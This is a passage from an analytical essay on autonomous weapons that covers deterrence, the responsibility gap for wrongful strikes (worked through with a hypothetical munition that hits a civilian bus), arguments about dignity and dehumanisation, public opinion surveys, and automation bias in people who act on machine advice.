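For now, these simulations bear on whether leaders should trust AI advice, and they are not evidence about autonomous weapons. In them, a language model reads a description of a crisis and picks a policy, as a president or an adviser would. The software in an autonomous weapon typically processes sensor data to determine whether a shape is a tank, and doesn't choose whether the country goes to war. A government could take advice from a reckless language model without owning any autonomous weapons, and even one with very cautious advisers could own drones that start a battle after misreading a glint of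 sunlight. The simulations would become more relevant to autonomous weapons if armies let language models command groups of them.

### Whether restraint invites attack

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that matching an opponent keeps the peace. In the payoff table, a state that holds back while its rival builds gets the worst result, and the rival may use its advantage to attack or make demands. An NDU Press article (2023) on how the United States might deter Chinese aggression against a partner in the Indo-Pacific gives the underlying logic, which is that a state deters aggression by making it more damaging or riskier for the aggressor. Large numbers of autonomous drones could do that for an island that an enemy has to reach by sea.

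RAND's war game gives the reply some support. The American and Japanese players left more decisions to humans and put more machines in exposed positions, while China did roughly the opposite. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the American and Japanese approach was less likely to cause escalation, but it let China decide when the conflict would intensify.

This is a good argument against giving up autonomous weapons unilaterally. It is weaker against an agreement that binds both sides, since such an agreement is meant to move them from 1 each to 3 each. The argument's strength then depends on how likely the other side is to cheat and how much damage it could do before anyone noticed.

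A state also doesn't need the same weapons as its rival to deter it. Laird expected Russia to respond to American autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, partly because it could not afford to match them. The RAND game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the idea of a tripwire force.

Some autonomous weapons would deter an attack but also make a crisis more dangerous. A swarm that could destroy an enemy's missile launchers in the first minutes of a war may deter that enemy, but it also creates strong pressure to fire the missiles early. Drones that wait near a beach to sink landing craft threaten only an invader, so they do not create strong pressure to strike first. Building either weapon would count as matching an opponent.

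Some restraint is worthwhile even if the other side refuses it. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about uncrewed aircraft and vessels operating near Chinese ones. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China rejected or broke the rules. Keeping a drone reliably away from a Chinese ship sacrifices little military advantage and makes an accidental clash less likely, whatever the Chinese ship does.

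## The argument that no one would be responsible

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. Some critics think this is reason enough not to use such weapons, even ones that never start or escalate a war. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which no human can be responsible for a harm because nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. Sparrow extended the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

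Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a very advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too much effort. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow argues that in this case nobody fairly could, in six steps:

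1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer fairly for the deaths.
2. The programmers can't, because the weapon learns from experience and makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence what the weapon attacks but don't determine it.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is left.
6. It is therefore wrong to use the weapon in war.

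Sparrow doesn't spell out the fifth step, but the argument needs it.

### Whether someone must answer for every death

Sparrow's main reason for the requirement is respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. A second, practical reason is that courts can't enforce the laws of war if they have nobody to try.

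Sparrow doesn't apply this requirement to every accident. Some deaths in war are nobody's fault, and Sparrow condemns a weapon only if such deaths are typical of it. That makes the requirement easier to accept but harder to use against autonomous weapons. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy tanks and it destroys a hundred, the commander intended that result and can be held responsible for all of it. Any gap in responsibility would cover only the attacks that nobody wanted.

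### The machine, the programmers and the commander

The claim that the machine itself cannot be responsible is the safest step in the argument. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, in a way that we would regret if that party turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, challenges this step for sophisticated robots, but nobody suggests that a present-day missile could be held responsible.

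Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. Sparrow also compares the makers of a learning weapon to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. This comparison understates the makers' responsibility, because a company can freeze a weapon's software before selling it, whereas parents can't stop their children from learning.

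That leaves the commander. Sparrow accepts that commanders who fire long-range artillery are responsible if a shell lands off target, because they took that risk when they decided to fire, and that existing autonomous weapons are no different. The argument is about future machines that form goals of their own. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. (The comparison also helps against *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which objects that the argument rests on an incoherent idea of the weapon. Children show that someone can make decisions without being fully responsible for them.)

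Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the example of child soldiers proves the opposite. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and Kony is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent and has to answer for the result. The same is true of a commander who sends out a half-competent machine.

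This reply is strong when unjust killings were likely, as they were with Kony. It is weaker if an army tested a weapon for years, had good reason to trust it, and then saw it do something terrible. But that looks like an accident, and Sparrow already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. The argument works against a weapon only if wrongful attacks are common enough to be typical of it, yet nobody was careless to risk them. These conditions seem unlikely to hold together for long, because a commander who knows that a weapon often kills the wrong people is reckless to use it.

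Responsibility can also fall on the government that bought the weapon, the officials who approved it, and the generals who decided what kinds of missions it was fit for.

### A bus on a supply road

The autonomous weapons that armies are building now don't choose their own goals, and they typically fail by misidentifying targets. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a weapon that is meant to attack a tank but hits a bus full of civilians.

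Suppose an army keeps munitions circling over a supply road. Their software has learned from thousands of images to recognise military trucks, and a munition dives on any it finds. One munition misidentifies a civilian bus as a military truck and kills 20 passengers.

The developer knew from tests that the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a truck, and put this in the manual. Its engineers could foresee that the weapon would sometimes hit a civilian vehicle, but not that it would hit this bus.

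The commander read the manual. If 200 civilian vehicles use the road each day, the munitions will mistake an average of one a day for a truck, and if the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one such mistake on any given day. If the army has closed the road and only two civilian vehicles a day get through, the chance is about 1%. The commander could not know in either case which vehicle the munitions would hit, but could easily foresee that they would soon hit one on the busy road.

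The operator had a video picture and a button to call off the attack. The munition reported a truck and struck three seconds later.

The state had approved the weapon and received reports from every unit that used it. It could therefore see a pattern that no single commander could, such as the weapon's tendency to confuse trucks with the long green buses common in that country.

People who ask who is responsible for the bus may want to know whether anyone deserves moral blame, whether anyone has committed a crime, whether the state owes the families compensation, or whether so many people share the fault that none of them will answer for it.

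### Moral blame

The commander is to blame for the attack on the busy road. Nobody could predict which vehicle the munition would hit, but that is no more an excuse than it is for a drunk driver who could not predict which pedestrian he would hit. The developer shares the blame if it hid its test results or never tested the software on buses. The operator is probably not to blame, because three seconds is too short to recognise a bus in a shaky picture and stop the attack.

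On the closed road there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this, and compare such a weapon to a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge for the conditions it is likely to face, an official must inspect it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is at fault for the deaths, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Likewise, public authorities should decide how reliable a weapon has to be, engineers should build it to that standard, and commanders should use it only within the limits set for it. If they all do this and the weapon still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame.

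One objection to the bridge comparison is that drivers benefit from a bridge, while the bus passengers never asked for the munition. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians do benefit if the weapon puts them at less risk than an all-human force would. They accept its use only on that condition, and say the risk must also be as low as the technology allows.

If autonomous weapons lower the threshold for attacking, as critics claim, they can fail Simpson and Müller's test even when they make fewer mistakes per target. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than the error rates of machines and humans in isolation. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles use a road each day. Pilots mistake one in 100 for a truck and autonomous munitions one in 200, but the army has only enough pilots to watch the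 road for a fifth of the day. The pilots see 40 of the vehicles and wrongly attack 0.4 a day on average. The munitions watch the road all day and wrongly attack one. Civilians on the road are therefore two and a half times as likely to die when the army uses the munitions.

### Criminal guilt

A criminal court would ask what the commander intended and knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), this excludes people who foresaw a risk and accepted it, and the ICC applied that strict reading to Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Additional Protocol I requires only that the attacker acted "wilfully", which lawyers have taken to include recklessness. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that several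 international courts have also treated recklessness as enough.

On the closed road, the commander has committed no crime under either treaty. On the busy road, accepting a 63% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle that day looks reckless, so a court that accepts recklessness could convict. The International Criminal Court probably would not, because it requires near certainty. If the munitions stay over the busy road for a week, the chance rises to 99.9%, which looks like certainty, but the prosecutor would have to persuade the judges to consider the week as a whole. The commander could also argue that the expected civilian deaths were not excessive compared with the value of cutting the supply road.

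Bo also points out that neither treaty makes it a separate war crime to attack without distinguishing soldiers from civilians, unless the expected civilian harm is excessive. Prosecutors have instead charged such attacks as attacks on civilians, an offence that fits people who meant to kill civilians better than people who knowingly risked killing them.

An operator who saw that the vehicle was a bus and did nothing might also be guilty. Under the laws of war, people carrying out an attack have a duty to suspend it if they expect it to be unlawful, and many national legal systems treat a failure to act as a crime when the person had a duty to act. Lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute does. The operator must also have been able to stop the attack, which is doubtful with three seconds to react and impossible if the enemy has jammed the radio link. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous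 weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of another article by Bo, concludes that in most cases where people work alongside such systems, even a lower standard of intent might not be enough to convict them.

### Command responsibility

Some lawyers hope to close the gap with command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists three elements: the commander must have had effective control over a subordinate, known or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against them.

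Supporters of this solution say that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over troops, because the commander can limit its mission or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders can do this with any weapon, and that such control does not make a howitzer a subordinate. The doctrine also requires the subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including a guilty mind, which a machine lacks.

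Command responsibility therefore doesn't cover the munition's mistake, though it could cover misconduct by the people around it. If operators regularly let the munitions hit vehicles they recognise as buses, and their commander knows and does nothing, the operators may be committing crimes and the commander may be liable for them. Commanders also remain liable for their own orders, so a commander who sent the munition to kill bus passengers would be guilty of murdering them, however autonomous the weapon was.

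### What the state owes

States are also responsible, even if nobody has found a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation if they break the rules. Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility don't include the state, which is the easiest to identify and the best able to pay.

The passengers' families might still get no compensation. If the attack was a reasonable mistake, the state can argue that it broke no rule and owes them nothing. The families would also have trouble suing. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) notes that the United States government is presumptively immune from civil suits, and that its contractors are immune too if they followed its specifications and didn't deliberately mislead the military.

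Governments sometimes compensate victims without admitting legal liability. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and the United States later paid the families $61.8 million on that basis. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree in advance to pay for whatever harm their autonomous weapons do, and adds that money doesn't establish blame or recognise that the victims were wronged. That is a good reason to seek accountability as well as payment, though payment may matter more than a conviction to a family that has lost its only earner.

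The state can also be at fault when every commander has been careful. Hathaway and Khan studied the American military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that errors often came from failures in the system, and that the military did little to learn from them. They argue that prosecuting more individuals would not fix this, and that it would be more effective to insist on states' legal duty to correct systems that keep causing the same mistakes. If three units have already reported that the munition attacks green buses and the state keeps issuing it unchanged, the state is at fault for the next such attack.

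### When everyone has a small share

Suppose instead that many people each made a small mistake. An engineer used too few pictures of buses, a tester skipped the local bus models, an official approved the weapon on too little evidence, an intelligence officer marked the road as carrying only military traffic, and the commander didn't check. The operator trusted them all. Any of them could have prevented the deaths, but each can blame the others.

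This diffusion of responsibility is nearly the opposite of Sparrow's gap, since several people did something wrong. The trouble is that nobody did enough wrong to deserve a punishment that fits 20 deaths. (Whether people in such a chain also *feel* less responsible is a separate matter, which psychologists have studied by experiment.)

Diffusion of responsibility can also put too much blame on one person. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites research finding that pilots continued to take the blame for aviation accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the bus case, the operator is the most likely scapegoat because they were the last person who could, in theory, have stopped the attack.

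This problem predates autonomous weapons. Hathaway and Khan describe ordinary air strikes in which the analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and both believe they did their jobs. Machine learning adds more people to the chain, including the workers who label the training images, in both autonomous weapons and AI targeting systems. Bo thinks the potential for error is even greater with targeting systems because they produce targets so quickly and in such numbers. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave much of the diffusion of responsibility in place.

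### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

Bo is answering the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that war already has an accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank isn't a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller says autonomous weapons should worry us about accountability only if they make the gap larger.

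The record supports Heller's premise. In 2015 an American gunship under the control of its human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 patients and staff. The military disciplined sixteen people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

Bo replies that we shouldn't accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that nobody can measure whether autonomous weapons widen it, because militaries don't publish good statistics on human error. Both points are fair, but neither makes this a good argument for a ban. If the law is too lenient towards careless killing, that is true whatever the weapon, and the remedy is to change the law. Heller's argument is also limited, because even if each error leaves the same gap as before, an army that attacks five times as often will probably cause more deaths that nobody answers for.

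### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is to decide in advance who will be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon does. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* similarly proposes a way to assign accountability when no individual is accountable in the usual sense.

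A general who signed such a cheque would have to explain to the families what happened to the bus, and perhaps resign. The general would also have a strong reason to ask for better tests. But agreeing in advance to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. If the general was careful and what happened was a one-in-a-hundred accident, prison would still be as unfair as Sparrow says.

A state can avoid the unfairness by punishing people for their own failures instead of the machine's. It could criminalise using a munition outside the conditions in which the developer tested it, or switching off its recording equipment. The commander on the busy road would then be guilty of breaking a rule that any officer can understand, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether 63% counts as certainty.

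### A ban or rules

Sparrow's original argument supports a ban on weapons that would choose their own goals, which few armies want. It also gives some support to a ban on weapons that go on learning after they leave the factory, because the commander could no longer rely on the developer's figure of one error in 200. By 2016, in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow was arguing that there is an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in at least some settings.

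Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that states should ban fully autonomous weapons because the obstacles to accountability are "insurmountable." The bus case doesn't support that argument. The commander on the busy road is blameworthy and, under some existing law, probably guilty. The commander on the closed road is neither, but nor would a careful artillery officer be.

Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) reports Bo's conclusion that a person can be guilty of failing to stop a weapon only if they could supervise and halt it, and that states should therefore adopt a treaty obligation to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Taken strictly, that obligation would forbid any munition that flies without a radio link, even one that searches only briefly over an empty road. An ordinary missile can't be called back either, so a better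 rule might allow weapons that nobody can recall but tightly limit where and for how long they may search.

The worries about blame and the diffusion of responsibility mostly support rules on design, testing and records. The developer would have to test the munition on the vehicles that use the roads where it will fly, and report the error rate for each type. The commander would have to write down how much civilian traffic to expect and sign the estimate, because otherwise any commander could claim afterwards that the road had been closed. The munition would have to transmit or store the image it acted on, and the state would have to collect the errors from all units and ground the weapon when a pattern appeared. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists citizens getting no explanation from public institutions among the gaps that philosophers have identified, and these records would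 help with that even where nobody is to blame.

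## Dehumanisation, dignity and public opinion

Some critics think autonomous weapons are dehumanising and would want to ban them even if the weapons never hit the wrong target and a general always answered for what they did. These critics mean at least three things by "dehumanising": that a machine cannot respect the person it kills, that reducing people to sensor data makes it easier to kill them, and that soldiers who run such a system gradually lose their restraint. The first claim is purely moral, so no test of the weapons could refute it. The other two are partly predictions about how people will behave, and they bear directly on the threshold for using force.

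### Whether a machine can respect the person it kills

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands as he ran. An autonomous weapon would have fired. Heyns (2017), a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, thought this difference mattered a great deal because a person can hope for mercy from a human enemy but not from a machine. Heyns also argued that each time force is used, "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold".

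In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Asaro (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from the law. He argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity all implicitly require human judgement, so handing the decision to use force to a machine breaks these rules whatever the result. Human Rights Watch adds that machines cannot understand the value of a life because they are not alive.

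Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, urge opponents to put dignity ahead of their other arguments. This makes tactical sense because the dignity objection rests on the weapon not being human, which engineers can't change by making it more accurate.

Heller (2023) gives the fullest reply in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything. It follows targeting rules that people gave it, so a person has decided to kill and can take that decision as seriously as any gunner. Attacking without knowing exactly whom or what the weapon will hit isn't new either. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine detected Soviet submarines by sound and fired a torpedo at any that came close. The people below a B-52 at 25,000 feet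 are as anonymous to its crew as an autonomous weapon's targets. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, likewise find that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human does the killing.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) accept that an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted drone do the same physical harm when they fire the same missile. They argue that the wrong lies in how the autonomous weapon picks its target, and that nobody should be hunted by a system that can't weigh whether that person deserves to be attacked. *On the pitfalls of technophilic reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), a later reply to Heller, adds that even a soldier who fires blindly into an area understands what it means to kill someone.

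This answer works for a bomb, which doesn't select anyone and is dropped by people who can think about who is underneath, but not for a landmine, which selects whoever steps on it. A consistent critic therefore has to object to anti-personnel mines as well. Most states have banned them, though mainly because mines go on killing civilians after a war ends.

Military vehicles are a harder case for the dignity argument. *War criminality* (2022), by the British group Article 36, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to vehicles. Yet a weapon that recognises a tank doesn't detect the crew inside, who die at least as anonymously as an infantryman would. The risk of attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers is a reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently, but it concerns who may lawfully be attacked, not dignity, and better sensors might remove it.

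Some critics say that people suffer more when a machine kills them. Heller replies that someone hit by a shell can't tell what fired it, and that some people might prefer the machine. A victim who pleads with a human soldier and is shot anyway also learns that the soldier could have shown mercy and chose not to.

A strict version of the dignity argument would forbid autonomous weapons even if they saved many lives, and few people would accept that. Heller quotes the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who object that machines can't kill for the right reasons. They concede that this might not matter enough if the weapons cut civilian casualties in a war from 10,000 to 1,000. Heyns, too, wrote in 2013 that there could be a duty to use robots if they complied with the law better than people do. Dignity seems to be a real consideration that a large enough saving of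 lives would outweigh.

### People as data

*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023), a report by Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that leads the push for a ban, objects that no person decides whom the weapon attacks. Renic and Schwarz describe how software selects the target instead. The software receives a camera image as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. A network trained on labelled pictures turns those numbers into a probability that the image shows, say, an enemy fighter, and the weapon attacks if the probability is above a limit that someone has set. The software may therefore select people to kill for reasons that have little to do with who they are or what they intend.

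Renic and Schwarz argue from history that sorting people into categories in this way weakens restraint. In Vietnam, the American military measured progress by counting enemy dead, which rewarded soldiers for killing. A conical hat or loose black clothes could be enough to make someone a potential enemy. An intelligence source said that analysts in the American drone campaigns called a man they were tracking a "selector" and stopped using his name. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but say they don't regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent.

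These cases are good evidence that categories and quotas can make killing easier for people, but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people did the killing in all of them. The software in an autonomous weapon has no restraint to weaken, so it can make killing easier only through the people who define the categories and set the limit. That danger is plausible, since a commander who wants more strikes can lower the limit from 95% to 80% without having to persuade any soldier to shoot at people who may be civilians.

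The effects of killing through a screen are less clear than critics sometimes suggest. Heller cites studies in which drone crews had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, which fits the idea that distance dulls feeling. But one study found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in pilots of crewed aircraft. Renic and Schwarz accept that many accounts describe drone strikes as intimate and distressing for the crews, and think the dehumanisation happened mostly among policymakers.

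### Restraint among the attackers

Renic and Schwarz take their account of the attackers from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres and identified three processes. Authorisation means that someone in charge orders or approves the violence, so those who carry it out no longer feel that the choice is theirs. Routinisation breaks the work into small repeated tasks, so people have fewer chances to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation means that the killers no longer see moral rules as applying to the victims. Kelman thought it also damaged the killers, who stop acting on their own values.

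Renic and Schwarz argue that an autonomous weapon itself acquires the authority, because operators rarely understand its calculations and have little choice but to trust them. The work is divided among programmers, analysts and officers, none of whom has to face the whole of it. *Lethal autonomous weapons and the rise of violence without moral restraints* (2026) extends the argument to "moral deskilling", the worry that soldiers who no longer make decisions about killing will lose the ability to make them well.

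Barack Obama's account of the American drone campaigns supports part of this. He said in 2020 that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to remind those involved that it wasn't target practice. This is unusually direct evidence from someone who controlled the threshold for using force, and it concerns weapons that people fired. Obama also said he had responded with reforms, so the loss of restraint was partial and reversible.

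Requiring a human to approve each attack would not necessarily prevent this loss. Schwarz and Renic describe Project Maven, an American AI targeting system whose operators might sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If routine wears down restraint, a person who presses "accept" all day may be less able to notice a wrongful attack than a commander who launches one autonomous weapon after an hour's thought. The argument therefore supports limits on pace and volume at least as much as a ban on autonomy.

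Nobody has yet shown that operators of autonomous weapons become more careless about killing than other soldiers. Renic and Schwarz conclude only that the weapons create conditions that "might facilitate moral infraction".

### The record of human soldiers

More broadly, Heller complains that critics compare machines with idealised soldiers. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they see what they expect to see. Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* cites a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General in which only 47% of American soldiers and 38% of marines who had served in Iraq agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily, and those who were very angry were twice as likely to behave unethically. These figures are a problem for arguments that rely on human soldiers to show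 the respect that machines lack.

Schwarz and Renic answer that no critic they know of thinks soldiers are mostly good. They accuse Heller of comparing real people with an ideal machine and of relying on manufacturers' claims. One such claim, that a system recognises weapons with "nearly 95% certainty", comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls.

Even if the software really were 95% accurate, that would be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 men a drone sees in a day are fighters, and its software classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians correctly. It will mark about 48 fighters and 48 civilians for attack. But human soldiers face the same problem, and they also mistake many civilians for fighters. Renic and Schwarz cite research that traced close to half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan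 to people misidentifying their targets.

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where it has shown that the weapon complies with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers would in the same situation. Heller expects machines to meet that test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city. If they never do, Heller promises to join the campaign against autonomous weapons. Heller points out that much of the law depends on visible signs, such as uniforms, which machines could learn to recognise. Proportionality fits this account less well, because no camera image shows how many civilian deaths would be excessive, so a commander would have to make that judgement before launch.

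The two sides also have different atrocities in mind. A machine won't murder a family in revenge for a dead comrade. But Renic and Schwarz are more worried about cold, organised killing, and a machine will kill every man in a village if its owner programs it to. Autonomous weapons could therefore improve the conduct of an army whose leaders want to obey the law but can't always control their troops, but they would remove the people who might refuse when leaders order the crimes themselves.

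Wood argues from the supporters' own optimistic assumptions. If a robot aims better than any human and doesn't need to protect itself, it could move closer and disable an enemy without killing. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so Wood concludes that the better such robots are, the harder it is to justify making them lethal. This is a good argument against the near-perfect robot that some supporters imagine, but it is weak against the cheap drones that armies are now buying, which explode on contact and can't control whether they wound or kill.

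Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier for democracies to go to war, and he thinks critics have understated it. If the weapons also spared foreign civilians, leaders would have one less reason to hold back. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, which makes this an objection to modern warfare in general. But that history doesn't make it harmless to lower the barrier to war further, and an effect that grows as the weapons become more humane is a serious problem for anyone who defends them by their results.

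### The public conscience in law

Public opinion has an unusual role in this debate because of the Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, when no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that if the public finds them abhorrent, using them would violate the clause.

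Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On the strongest reading, public conscience alone can make a weapon unlawful. On a weaker reading, the clause is only a reminder that what treaties don't forbid isn't automatically allowed. The weaker reading seems safer, at least when the evidence of public conscience is polling, because otherwise a weapon's legality could change from year to year as opinion shifted.

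For years the campaign's main evidence was polling by Ipsos for Human Rights Watch. In 2018, about 61% of respondents across many countries opposed autonomous weapons. That poll is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and respondents gave a general opinion without being given a situation or an alternative weapon to consider. Some of those who opposed autonomous weapons may simply have disliked war.

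### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives much more detail. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

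| Role of the AI | Not directly lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Advises a human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts autonomously | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

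In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones, and they rated the autonomous system that destroys enemy units lowest. Among the lethal uses, support fell at each step from decision support to full autonomy. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was larger in the European countries than in China and Taiwan, where support was higher overall.

Although the autonomous lethal system was the least accepted, its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. In the other eight countries, people were on average neutral or mildly in favour. (Jungherr and colleagues put the middle of the scale at 3.5 in one passage, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI, so two people in the same country are likely to disagree about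 it far more than the averages of two countries differ.

The wording probably raised support for the autonomous system, because the question described a defence system and mentioned "enemy units", which could be vehicles. A drone that hunts for individual men would presumably have scored lower. The six uses also differ in more than autonomy, so the survey can't show exactly how much removing the human lowers support.

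### Principle or expected results

If people oppose autonomous weapons on principle, better technology shouldn't change their minds. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a 2023 experiment on 999 Americans, tested whether it does. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which a commander on a UN-mandated mission against insurgents could send either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one, then said which drone they preferred. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in who would be responsible for civilian deaths.

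Respondents clearly preferred the remotely piloted drone at first. But when the autonomous drone was described as even slightly less likely to misidentify targets, opinion shifted quickly and substantially towards it. Telling people that military officers would be accountable made no detectable difference, which suggests that the responsibility gap worries philosophers more than the public. A follow-up survey found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more opposed to autonomous drones.

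This doesn't seem to be unique to Americans. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to such information, although overall support was higher in China.

Jungherr and colleagues measured principled objections more directly, by asking whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control and that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Those who strongly agreed were no less supportive of military AI as a whole. They were less supportive of the autonomous lethal system, but people's general view of whether AI benefits society predicted support for that system about four times as strongly. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they expected rival states to use it anyway.

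Most opposition therefore seems to rest on expected results, especially the fear that machines will kill the wrong people, and a smaller part on principle. The experiments may exaggerate how easily this opposition would disappear. Participants had to take the stated error rates as fact, while a real government would be asking voters to believe its own figures about a secret weapon. They also chose between two drones for an attack that was already going ahead, so someone who preferred the more accurate drone may still think that using either is wrong.

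Surveys can test claims about what the public believes, but they can't show whether autonomous killing is wrong. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, and that didn't settle whether it was right. The survey findings on autonomous weapons contradict both campaigners who say that the public conscience condemns these weapons whatever they achieve and governments that assume nobody minds. Campaigners who rest their legal case on polls must also accept the polls when opinion moves the other way. *Algorithmic Aversion* warns that if autonomous weapons prove more accurate than human-operated ones, the public may start to demand them.

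Pollsters have also mostly surveyed people who are unlikely to face an autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues left out countries at war, including Ukraine, where people have reason both to want autonomous drones against the Russian army and to fear Russia's. Ukrainians might answer very differently from people in Madrid. The public conscience is supposed to protect the people a weapon might kill, so it ought to include their views.

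## Experiments on people who act on a machine's advice

In the January 2026 survey of nine countries, people were more comfortable with AI that suggests attacks to a human than with AI that attacks by itself. Many proposals for limits reflect the same preference. But a human in the loop adds little protection if that person approves whatever the software proposes. Psychologists test whether people make the decision themselves by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

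### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The system's automated identification failed, and the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

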